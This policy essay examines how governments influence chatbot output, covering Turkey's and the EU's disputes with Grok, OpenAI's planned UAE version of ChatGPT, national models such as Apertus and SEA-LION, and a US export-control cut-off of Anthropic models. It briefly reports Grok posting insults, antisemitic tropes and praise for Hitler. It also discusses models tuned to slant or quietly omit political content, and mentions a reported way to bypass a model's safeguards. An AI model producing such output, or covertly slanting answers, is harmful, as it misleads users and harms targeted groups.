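Turkey's dispute with Grok was partly about a faulty product and partly about whom the law protects from insult. Few companies want their chatbot to swear at a politician's mother, and Reuters reported that Grok was removing posts with antisemitic tropes and praise for Hitler at about the same time. The vulgarity was probably one sign of a badly judged update. But Turkish law would also punish a milder insult, and the prosecutor's case depended on who was insulted. A less vulgar Grok would have avoided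 the July dispute, but whether it may mock Erdoğan would still be unsettled.

The EU's objections to Grok go beyond sexual images. On 19 September 2025, the Commission sent X questions that covered Grok's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. American law protects much hateful speech that some European countries prosecute, so part of that inquiry would count as a clash of norms under the test.

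Countries that share an objection to a chatbot can also make different demands of it. xAI told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market with a "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. The worldwide complaint was about sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. A ban on all pornography is much stricter, and many Europeans would reject it for adults. Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, accepts that governments should tackle sexual images of children but warns of censorship "masked as safety".

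### What each tool changed

The Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* sorts government influence into five types: hard governance, soft governance, investment, procurement and informal influence. Court orders and blocks are hard governance, India's advisory is closer to soft governance, and Chandrasekhar's post is informal influence, although it carried a threat of prosecution. The American rules for federal purchases fall under procurement. The table compares what followed each government's action in these disputes.

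| Government | Tool | Known result | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 | Minister's accusation | Google changed something in Gemini | Google did not specify |
| India, 2024 | Advisory to AI platforms | No clear change to a model | – |
| Turkey, July 2025 | Court order against about 50 posts | Access to the posts blocked | Turkey |
| Turkey, September 2025 | Court order against Grok's X account | X had not complied when the order became public | – |
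| Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Blocks on the whole chatbot | X promised safeguards and regained access | Both countries |
| EU, 2026 | Formal investigation | No decision by 3 December | – |

The table leaves out X's limits on image editing because they can't be credited to any single government. X had introduced the new safeguards by 26 January, when the Commission opened its investigation, so the investigation can't have caused them. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia probably contributed, as did bad publicity and the threat of action elsewhere. The limit to paying subscribers applied to users regardless of where they lived, so these changes reached well beyond those two countries.

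Speed and legal force explain little about why some government actions had effects in more countries than others. Turkey's court acted quickly and under criminal law, but it affected only what people in Turkey could see. The image dispute was different because many governments wanted roughly the same thing. When a company faces the same complaint everywhere, it saves effort by fixing the model once. If only one government objects, blocking a few posts there is easier and doesn't annoy users elsewhere. Two companies and a handful of governments are too few to establish this as a rule. The explanation also doesn't cover companies that adapt their models in advance or negotiate a version for one country.

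Calvet-Bademunt, who works at The Future of Free Speech, sees a greater risk that national limits will spread, because many technology companies apply one policy worldwide. He notes that about one in five American voters has asked a chatbot about elections or politics. His research with colleagues on 12 countries and regions found that governments often control chatbots through existing laws, such as those on national security or anti-state propaganda. India, Turkey and the EU all applied laws written for platforms or human speakers. A count of new AI laws would therefore miss much of the legal pressure on models.

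### Secrecy about government requests

All of these disputes became public, sometimes because the government wanted them to. An accusation on X shows voters that a minister is defending the prime minister. A private call to a company's local office leaves no public record, and even a formal order can stay hidden for a time. İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression group, revealed the September order against Grok, and Grok's account posted that it had learned of the ruling from the group's website.

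In 2026 the Oversight Board tried to find out how often governments make such requests by sending freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or models' answers, to have a model produce or withhold particular information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions and factual claims. No agency provided the information, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* by Board member Asare-Kyei (2026).

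Twelve of the 16 replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy. These were all six Brazilian agencies, Germany's Federal Network Agency, three of the four Indian agencies, and Britain's Home Office and its media regulator, Ofcom. The other four gave different reasons or none:

- India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal.
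- London's Metropolitan Police had no relevant policy and would neither confirm nor deny the rest, citing national security and criminal investigations among other grounds.
- Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that the search would cost too much, then did not answer a narrower request.
- South Africa's communications department never formally replied.

An agency with no records may never have contacted an AI company, or it may have done so by telephone or filed the contact under something else. Researchers should therefore not count these replies as zero contacts. In India, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was one of three agencies that reported no information or policy. Its junior minister had accused Google over Gemini in a post on X two years earlier, and the government's advisory had asked AI platforms to report back. The ministry's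 reply may be accurate, since the post was not a formal request and the advisory went to the whole industry, but a researcher who relied on it would have missed the best-known Indian case.

The choice of countries also limits the exercise. The Board chose five countries whose governments often ask social media companies to remove posts or hand over data, and which have workable information laws. The sample did not include Turkey, Indonesia or Malaysia. Governments that press companies hardest may also be the least likely to answer questions about it, so even full replies from these five could not have produced a reliable worldwide total.

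Companies publish slightly more. Asare-Kyei reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the model's answers, how many they comply with, and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to restrict content, under which it may notify affected users. But the companies reveal almost nothing about what they discuss with governments, such as whether an official asked for a gentler description of a president.

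Government demands for users' conversations can affect political speech without changing the model. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes "reverse searches", in which police start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. American investigators used one to identify a ChatGPT user in a child abuse inquiry, a request Abdalla considers properly limited. In a country that jails people for insulting the king, police could use the same method to find everyone who had asked for a flyer against him. People who suspected this might stop asking, and a test of the model's refusals would not detect that.

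Any count of public disputes is a minimum, and is skewed towards cases that ministers, courts or campaigners chose to publicise. Researchers could find more cases by giving models the same political prompts every month from internet addresses in several countries. If a model suddenly refused more questions about a ruler, but only for users in that ruler's country, that would be good evidence of a local change. It wouldn't show whether an official demanded the change or the company made it out of caution.

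## A version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

News emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). Governments and AI companies usually negotiate such projects in private. The UAE's government might help decide what a chatbot writes before anyone uses it, whereas India's minister and Turkey's court objected to answers that chatbots had already given.

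### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI officials told Semafor, the news site that broke the story, that the tuned version was for the UAE government's use. Unnamed people familiar with the project said the version would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

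That last claim comes from one person describing what the customer wanted, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The details were still under discussion. Albergotti expected the model to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and said it "may come with content restrictions".

Training a new model for each country would cost too much, so OpenAI adds post-training to an existing one. According to a person at OpenAI who knows the technique, small adjustments can help a model make better use of the dialect samples already in its pretraining text. But post-training can also change a model's politics, as in the earlier worked example, so we can't tell from the method whether OpenAI would change only the model's Arabic.

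G42 also has close ties to the Emirati state and to OpenAI's investors. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. When Semafor published its report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion. G42 and OpenAI became partners in October 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. These ties could make it hard for OpenAI to refuse a request from Abu Dhabi, though there is no public evidence that anyone has used them to influence ChatGPT's answers.

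### The agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI. News reports of the signing do not mention a tuned ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has launched or cancelled one.

One agreement covers software that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software converts a set of regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and that officials still make the final decisions. The government describes this as a step towards an "AI-native" state, but so far it consists of a single pilot on food imports, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Checking import paperwork hardly requires a model to follow a political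 line. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior official dated the start of the partnership to early 2026. Semafor published its report at about that time, but nothing public connects the two projects.

The national oil company and a state investment fund will use OpenAI's models for business decisions under two other agreements. The fourth agreement could affect political speech more. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, a report from the state news agency, describes a five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to promote AI in government, business and education. If OpenAI has finished a tuned model, this agreement could spread its use well beyond government offices.

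### Red lines and consumer promises

OpenAI (2025) launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which offered partner governments a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. On the day of Semafor's report, OpenAI published its policy on localisation, which means adapting one global model to a country's language, law and customs. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that few countries can build the most advanced models, so most need to adapt someone else's.

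OpenAI sets "red lines" for every deployment, including those for governments. It will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance. It also will not allow anyone to use them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode "participation in civic processes". It commits to protecting users' privacy as well.

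OpenAI's other promises cover only products it provides directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI encourages developers and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but does not require them to.

| OpenAI's commitment | Consumer ChatGPT | Organisations' versions |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Applies | Applies |
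| Users can easily get trustworthy safety-critical information | Applies | Encouraged |
| Localisation may change language or tone, but not the "substance or balance of facts" | Applies | Encouraged |
| Each answer tells users what type of content is missing for legal reasons, and why | Applies | Encouraged |
| Each answer identifies any added information | Applies | Encouraged |

A chatbot for Emirati officials probably belongs in the right-hand column. If so, OpenAI has not promised those officials an unaltered balance of facts, and it has promised nothing to citizens who read what the officials write with the chatbot. The red lines do apply, but OpenAI hasn't explained whether a chatbot that favours a ruling family would count as large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's promise about system messages and objectivity doesn't apply, because it also covers only the company's own products, and post-training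 is not a system message.

OpenAI's consumer promises would cover the tuned version if OpenAI offered it to Emiratis directly. Those promises might not apply if G42 or a ministry offered the same model to the public under its own name.

OpenAI still plans to offer the global ChatGPT in the UAE and adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content. This version could have far more users than the government's, since *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. All the consumer promises apply to users of the global version, except where legal compliance requires otherwise. The October 2025 Model Spec bars localisation from overriding any rule above guideline level, the lowest, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy does not repeat that phrase, but it allows OpenAI to omit content for legal reasons if it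 tells the user.

This exception conflicts with the promise about balance, because an answer that lacks one side's arguments is unbalanced even with a clear notice beneath it. A government could change the balance of ChatGPT's answers by passing a law, although users would know that something was missing.

### The version for Estonian students

OpenAI is also piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The company has not described any political limits on it. Adapting ChatGPT to a school curriculum seems very different from having it repeat a monarchy's political line.

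But curricula also have political content. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country, which Russia's government disputes, and a tutor that followed the curriculum would presumably give the Estonian account. Few people outside Russia would object. Unlike Emiratis, Estonians can criticise their curriculum in the press and vote out the government responsible for it, so they have ways to correct a slanted tutor. Despite this difference, OpenAI's policy sets the same red lines for a democracy and a monarchy. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, so the consumer promises probably don't bind it either.

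### Three requests under the policy

No answers from the Emirati version are public, so any account of how the policy would apply to a particular request is an interpretation. The analysis below assumes someone in Dubai is using ordinary ChatGPT.

Suppose she asks why some people support gay rights. The Model Spec's rule of objectivity covers moral questions. Because the rule is at user level, localisation can't override it except to comply with the law. If no law applies, she should get the same substance as a user in London. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a chatbot might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law. OpenAI's policy instead requires the message to state what type of information is missing and why. The difference matters to a nervous user, because a law against promoting something doesn't necessarily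 make it illegal to ask about it.

The policy leaves open who decides whether explaining an argument counts as promoting it. A ministry might read the law broadly, and a company worried about its licence might read it even more broadly. On this analysis, the user gets either a full answer or a partial one with a notice. The promise of safety-critical information should also let a gay traveller find out what the law punishes.

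Suppose she asks for a flyer criticising the UAE's president. The Model Spec tells models to argue for almost any point of view on request, and its examples include arguing that Stalin was a good leader and criticising OpenAI. This rule also has user-level authority. ChatGPT should therefore write the flyer, or tell her which content it has left out because of the law.

OpenAI would find it harder to disclose that a flyer had been toned down. If a filter deletes a paragraph, OpenAI can record the deletion and tell the user. But if OpenAI has trained the model to be polite about the monarchy, the model would write a mild flyer from the start, with no deletion to report. The user might think it was the best the model could do. OpenAI has promised to disclose omissions but has not explained how it would detect this kind. A root-level rule against facilitating "illicit behavior" adds uncertainty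 because it does not specify which country's law applies. On this analysis, OpenAI owes the user a flyer or a notice, but she may get neither without knowing it.

The third request is about a disputed border. Iran controls three islands in the Gulf, Abu Musa and the Greater and Lesser Tunbs, that the UAE also claims. If she asks whose they are, the promise about facts means ChatGPT must give her the same account of the dispute as it gives a user in London. If Emirati law required a statement that the islands belong to the UAE, OpenAI would have to identify that statement as an addition.

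Localisation is allowed to change language, so ChatGPT could presumably write "Arabian Gulf" in Dubai and "Persian Gulf" elsewhere, but many Iranians would consider that choice substantive. The Model Spec also tells models to give views space in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, but it does not specify whether that means acceptance worldwide or in the user's country. On this analysis, the facts should stay the same in Dubai, but the name of the sea and the space given to each claim could vary. A government version has more freedom. Emirati diplomats would want it to present their claim as fact in an official letter, which is unobjectionable because everyone expects diplomats to argue for their own side.

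The policy has another gap that could affect all three requests. The rule that a model should never avoid a topic just because it is controversial is only a guideline, so the ban on overriding higher rules does not protect it. OpenAI illustrates this rule with the Tiananmen Square massacre, and writes that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "is itself a form of agenda". A localised ChatGPT that declined to discuss the islands at all might not technically violate the ban, but its refusal would be hard to reconcile with the promise about the balance of facts. A nearby passage in the Model Spec also prohibits models from steering users by refusing to engage with controversial topics.

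### Blocking posts and shaping answers

OpenAI's defenders can point out that Facebook, Google and Apple have long censored content to operate in some countries. Turkey's first order against Grok followed that model, because it applied to existing posts that people outside Turkey could still read.

A chatbot writes its answers on request, so a company cannot work through a list of posts as it could on social media. It has to anticipate questions and train the model or build filters to handle them. The answers also vary, and some users find ways around the restrictions. Albergotti concludes that governments will find AI harder to control than social media, especially as open-weight models become small enough to run on a phone. Dissidents could share versions tuned to question their rulers.

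He is probably right about people who are determined to get an answer, but others may find this kind of censorship harder to notice than a blocked post. The person who wrote a blocked post can complain, and a researcher can compare what users see in two countries. When a tuned model leaves out a paragraph, there is no author to complain. OpenAI's promised notices would reveal some of these omissions, but only to users of its consumer products.

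### Arguments for and against country versions

A company operating in a country generally has to obey its laws or leave. If OpenAI left the UAE, people there would lose help with programming and homework as well as with politics. The head of a political advisory firm, whom Computer Weekly did not name, expected any existing restriction on speech in the UAE to apply to OpenAI too. On that view, a localised ChatGPT would add no new censorship.

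This is a reasonable defence of omitting what the law prohibits, but it does not justify adopting the monarchy's political line. A ban on insulting a ruler doesn't oblige anyone to praise him, so a company that trained its model to praise him would need another justification.

Defenders can also argue that local versions are more useful, since an official in Abu Dhabi benefits from a model that understands the local dialect and regulations. But OpenAI can teach a model both without changing its politics, so this argument supports the Estonian pilot and the food-import checks but not a model that follows the monarchy's political line.

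The argument that AI should respect local custom is harder to answer, because a single global model also has norms, and many of them come from California. Zhang and colleagues found demand for more traditional or security-minded answers, which supports the argument. But their survey did not cover the Middle East, and a monarchy's wishes are poor evidence of its subjects' opinions. Most UAE residents are foreign nationals, so it isn't obvious whose customs a local version should respect.

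OpenAI presented its programme as an alternative to the "authoritarian versions of AI" that governments might otherwise choose. If OpenAI turned the UAE down, G42 could tune an open-weight model without any red lines, so a refusal might achieve little. But OpenAI's description of democratic AI includes "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". A ChatGPT that spread a monarchy's views would be hard to reconcile with that standard, even if the UAE could have got a similar model elsewhere.

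Opponents can go further and accuse OpenAI of complicity. Training a model to favour a ruler takes more active help than removing a post on a court's orders, because the developer's staff have to choose examples of what the ruler would like to read. OpenAI could reply that the global ChatGPT remains available in the UAE, so people can compare the two. But that helps only people who are free to choose, and a civil servant may have to use the official version at work.

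If OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that followed one monarchy's line, it would need a reason to refuse the next government that asked for the same. Computer Weekly reports that G42 has made deals to help Thailand, Kazakhstan, Turkey and Malaysia develop what it calls "responsible AI". There is no evidence that these deals involve OpenAI's models, but Thailand and Turkey are among the jurisdictions the Oversight Board describes as restrictive. A published policy gives OpenAI some grounds for refusing such requests, and those grounds would be stronger if the red lines explicitly covered political favouritism.

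Finally, country versions could give different publics different facts. The Decoder warns that AI-generated text now reaches every part of society, so even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. Defenders can fairly reply that newspapers and textbooks already differ between countries. But readers of a state newspaper usually know who publishes it, while someone using a tuned ChatGPT might assume it gives the same answers everywhere. OpenAI could address much of this concern by extending its consumer promises to government versions. The UAE could still have its dialect and its permit checks, but users would see a notice wherever facts had been changed for legal reasons.

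## Countries that build their own models

A government that wants a model with local norms can commission a national model, built by a team in the country for the country's own use, instead of asking OpenAI for one. Officials often call this sovereign AI. The UAE backs a family of models called Falcon alongside its dealings with OpenAI. A national project can train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one, and adapting is far cheaper. Switzerland's Apertus was trained from scratch, while Singapore's SEA-LION and the Indian company Sarvam AI's Sarvam-M were adapted from American, Chinese and French models.

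### Apertus and the Swiss charter

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. About 60% of the text was in English, and the team did not use a list of possible Swiss sources in pretraining, so little about the pretraining text was Swiss.

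The Swiss norms come mostly from post-training. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Some articles, such as those on clear writing and preventing harm, would suit a chatbot anywhere, while others, such as the one on collective decision-making, sound more Swiss. No heading concerns criticism of rulers, so a request for a flyer against a president would fall under general principles such as courtesy and preventing harm.

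Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article of the charter. Among those with an opinion, agreement averaged 97.3%, and no article got less than 92.6%. The team concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values. But people in Brazil might have approved just as strongly of accurate answers and human control. The team didn't survey anyone outside Switzerland or offer respondents a rival charter.

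To apply the charter, the team first had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B pick out ideologically controversial prompts. Its choices matched human labels 73% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Additions from PRISM and another dataset brought the total to 72,698 controversial prompts. Several Llama and Qwen models and an early Apertus wrote answers to them. Qwen3-32B then read the whole charter and rated how well each answer followed it, from 1 to 9, and training pushed Apertus towards the higher-rated answers. For uncontroversial prompts, a reward model built on Meta's Llama scored the answers.

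A Chinese model helped decide which questions were controversial and which answers were the most Swiss. It was given the Swiss text to work from, which limits the influence of its own leanings, but they could still affect how it interpreted vague clauses.

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 and renamed the document the Apertus Charter (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). This time, a newer Qwen model read each answer alongside the charter and suggested improvements. The team then trained Apertus towards the answer it would have given with those suggestions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apertus followed the charter more closely when it criticised its own answers instead, but its mathematics performance fell by about 3%, so the team kept the Qwen model.

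They also released the 70-billion-parameter version without the charter stage, because the stage seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. They later traced the problem to a configuration error. Skipping the stage probably made little difference to the model's charter score, since earlier preference training had raised it by 21 points and the corrected stage would have added about 2. Still, the team twice prioritized mathematical ability over closeness to the charter.

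### SEA-LION and its foreign base models

Singapore decided to build SEA-LION in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. Its developer is AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that the main aim was to learn how to train language models. The paper is a guide for governments, and its authors include builders of both SEA-LION and Apertus. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the minister said that SEA-LION is a base model grounded in regional context and doesn't compete with the world's most advanced models. It is one of two national models under a S$70 million government programme.

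AI Singapore trained the first version of its model from scratch because the licence for Meta's original Llama prohibited commercial use. Once companies began releasing better models on looser terms, it switched to adapting them because that takes far less computing. According to figures Lu and colleagues collected, pretraining the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while AI Singapore adapted a Llama model of the same size in about 76,000.

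*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes models built on Llama and Google's Gemma for 11 languages. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection adds versions built on Qwen and Apertus, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) adds versions built on Nemotron 3, from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

The cultural aim is to represent Southeast Asian languages and ways of life that foreign developers neglect. Some of the knowledge this requires was not online, so the builders had to interview people about subjects such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped create data.

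SEA-LION's latest technical report has nothing as explicit as the Swiss charter and no section on political or religious limits. AI Singapore's test suite, SEA-HELM, checks whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate prompts and answers. But Southeast Asia includes democracies, monarchies and one-party states, so "regional values" can't determine whether a model should write a flyer against Thailand's king. On subjects that AI Singapore's training examples don't cover, SEA-LION's answers probably depend on whichever foreign model it was built on.

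### What the Qwen version inherits

Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 is Alibaba's Qwen3-32B further trained on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to Alibaba Cloud. Lu and colleagues list 36 trillion tokens of original training text for Qwen3, so the regional text added roughly 0.3%. That text probably influences the model more than its share suggests because it came last in training, but most of the model's information about the world still comes from text that Alibaba chose.

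The amount of regional text used in training also depends on the base model. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 was given about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, while the Qwen version was given about 100 billion in seven, without Khmer or Lao. The two versions may therefore differ in how well they serve Cambodian users, even though they share a name and a national sponsor.

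The next Qwen version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, also keeps Alibaba's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer designed for other languages can break a word into many small pieces. This makes the model slower to run and harder to train, and more local training text can't fully make up for it. When AI Singapore measured this problem in the Nvidia-based version, Nvidia's tokenizer produced about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as SEA-LION's earlier one.

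The model may also inherit political bias, since censorship in Chinese base models can survive later training. This matters in Southeast Asia, where Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. A Vietnamese official who asked a Singaporean model about the dispute could get an answer that favours Beijing. It is unclear whether this happens, but it would be easy to test. AI Singapore offers versions of SEA-LION built on American, Chinese and Swiss models, so researchers could ask each the same questions about the disputed islands. If only the version built on Qwen, the Chinese model, favoured China's claims, the base model would be the likely cause.

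A model built on American ones can inherit how they handle political subjects. AI Singapore post-trained SEA-LION v4.8 by having a larger Nvidia model score its answers token by token, which taught it to choose the tokens the Nvidia model would have chosen. AI Singapore then merged the result with Nvidia's own finished models. If the Nvidia model avoids a political subject, this method would teach SEA-LION to avoid it too.

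### Do national models fit local values better?

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones. The best of the Indian models was Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI built on Mistral 3.1. It has 24 billion parameters and covers Hindi and nine other Indian languages. The researchers studied the models' answers rather than the rules or data behind them, and used India and the United States as points of comparison.

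For one test, they took 94 questions from Pew's international surveys on which Indians and Americans gave different answers. They measured how similar a model's spread of answers was to each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

A tilt of 1 means fully Indian, and −1 means fully American. If the two publics have a similarity of 0.5, and a model scores 0.6 for India and 0.7 for the United States, its tilt is (0.6 − 0.7) / 0.5, or −0.2. Sarvam-M averaged about −0.22, further towards the United States than the Mistral model it was based on. No model leaned towards India by a statistically significant amount. Some of the Indian models had a tilt close to zero, which the researchers count as a failure for a model meant for Indians.

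One survey question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it somewhat or very good and 17% very bad. In the United States, 63% called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. This does not match Indian opinion, but a chatbot that recommended military rule would alarm many Indians.

The researchers also used ten World Values Survey questions to place the models on the map of traditional and secular values that other teams have used. With ordinary prompts, every Indian model was farther from the average Indian than the average American was. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only 6% closer.

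Local training did not reliably add knowledge of Indian customs either. On 46 multiple-choice questions about India, one Indian model scored 45%, compared with 57% for its Llama base, and another scored 53%, compared with 50% for its Gemma base. Sarvam-M scored 79% and Mistral 81%. That last gap is about one question, so it means little, even though the researchers report it as statistically significant after asking each question 120 times. All the models did better on questions about America, but there were only 20 of those and they may have been easier.

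Finally, 115 Indians wrote short pieces on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some wrote without help, while others got suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or exoticised India. This writing task is closer to everyday use than a survey question, though each group had only 24 to 36 people.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text that reflects Indian life, especially in pretraining. That fits their results, but they didn't test it by training a model on more such text. The models they studied are also old now, and most were small. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, a paper from July 2026, cites their conclusion and describes related research on a "cultural data funnel", in which cultural content becomes scarcer at each later stage of training.

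The SEA-LION results from September 2026 point the other way, at least for the larger model. These are scores on SEA-HELM's cultural tests, where zero is what random guessing would earn:

| Language | Nvidia 120B | SEA-LION 120B | Better of two Nvidia 30B models | SEA-LION 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Filipino | 53 | 72 | 64 | 65 |
| Indonesian | 49 | 68 | 56 | 58 |
| Malay | 41 | 55 | 32 | 45 |
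| Tamil | 19 | 47 | 10 | 3 |
| Thai | 50 | 62 | 66 | 49 |
| Vietnamese | 35 | 51 | 63 | 50 |

The 120-billion-parameter SEA-LION outscored its base model in all seven languages. The smaller SEA-LION beat both Nvidia models in three languages and lost to at least one of them in another three. In Thai and Vietnamese, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model with no Southeast Asian adaptation outscored even the larger SEA-LION. Regional training therefore raised scores a great deal in some cases, but switching to a different general-purpose model sometimes raised them more.

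These results contradict the Indian ones less directly than they seem to, because the cultural tests mostly measure whether a model understands how local things and customs relate to each other, not whether its opinions match the public's. The Filipino tests also measure whether it responds appropriately to everyday situations. Some of the gains must also come from better command of the language. Nvidia's large model scored only 5 out of 100 in Burmese across all subjects, so it could hardly have shown any knowledge of Burmese culture. AI Singapore also designed the tests, with native speakers' help, and used them to grade its own model.

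Local training can clearly improve a model's command of neglected languages and, with enough capacity, its knowledge of local customs. There is little sign so far that it brings a model's values closer to the public's. Neither project tested whether people approve of what the model will write about their rulers.

### Five motives

Poor results on values don't make national models pointless, because governments build them for several reasons. Lu and colleagues discuss most of these, and some are much easier to satisfy with an adapted foreign model than others:

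| Motive | Example | Is an adapted foreign model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Language quality | SEA-LION's work on Burmese and Tamil | Mostly, but a poor tokenizer limits the gains |
| Control of data | Translating confidential documents within the country | Yes, if the country runs the model itself |
| Industrial policy | Singapore's training of AI engineers | Partly, since they get less practice in pretraining |
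| Security of access | Keeping a service going if a foreign supplier withdraws | Yes for the downloaded copy, no for later versions |
| Values | The Swiss charter | Doubtful, since the base model's norms can persist |

The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026). Any competent open-weight model run on the canton's own computers would protect the documents equally well, whatever political norms it carried, so the charter is irrelevant to this use.

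Industrial policy can justify building a model that few people use, because the engineers keep the skills they gain. Lu and colleagues warn that a country which postpones this learning finds it harder to catch up later. They accept that some countries, such as those that will continue to depend on farming or mining, may reasonably prefer to buy. They build national models themselves, so they have an interest in the case for building, but they advise governments with little money or expertise to adapt existing models rather than pretrain their own.

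Cheaply adapting an existing model is least effective when a country's motive is to reflect its own values, though politicians may find that motive the easiest to explain to voters. A ministry that announces a culturally faithful chatbot and then lightly retrains Qwen or Llama may get one that has better grammar but expresses much the same opinions as the original model.

### When Washington cut off Fable and Mythos

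In June 2026, the United States gave other governments a reason to want their own models that was unrelated to the content of a model's answers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

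The government cited national security. Anthropic's understanding was that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

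A company in Zurich that relied on Fable would have lost access for nearly three weeks under the order, whether or not the Swiss approved of its answers. OpenAI's country versions can adapt what a model says, but they would not protect users against such an order. The American AI Exports Program would not protect them either if Washington were willing to restrict the same products it promotes.

A national model would be only a partial substitute. One of the Apertus project's leaders says it isn't meant to compete with private companies' most advanced models, and AI Singapore made the main model of SEA-LION v4 smaller than its predecessor because users in the region wanted something cheaper to run. Either could keep a translation service or a public helpline running during a cut-off, but neither could do everything that Fable does. A downloaded copy of a foreign open-weight model would protect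 against a cut-off about as well. Lu and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers of models, chips and energy, since a country that trains its own model on imported chips can still lose access to new chips.

### Control by the state or by a foreign company

Lu and colleagues argue that language models control "the narrative layer of citizen interaction". They write that a government that relies on someone else's model may lose its say over how the model treats history or national identity, while one that owns its model can keep the answers consistent with national norms. A minister in a restrictive jurisdiction could use the same argument to defend a chatbot that refuses to write a flyer against the king.

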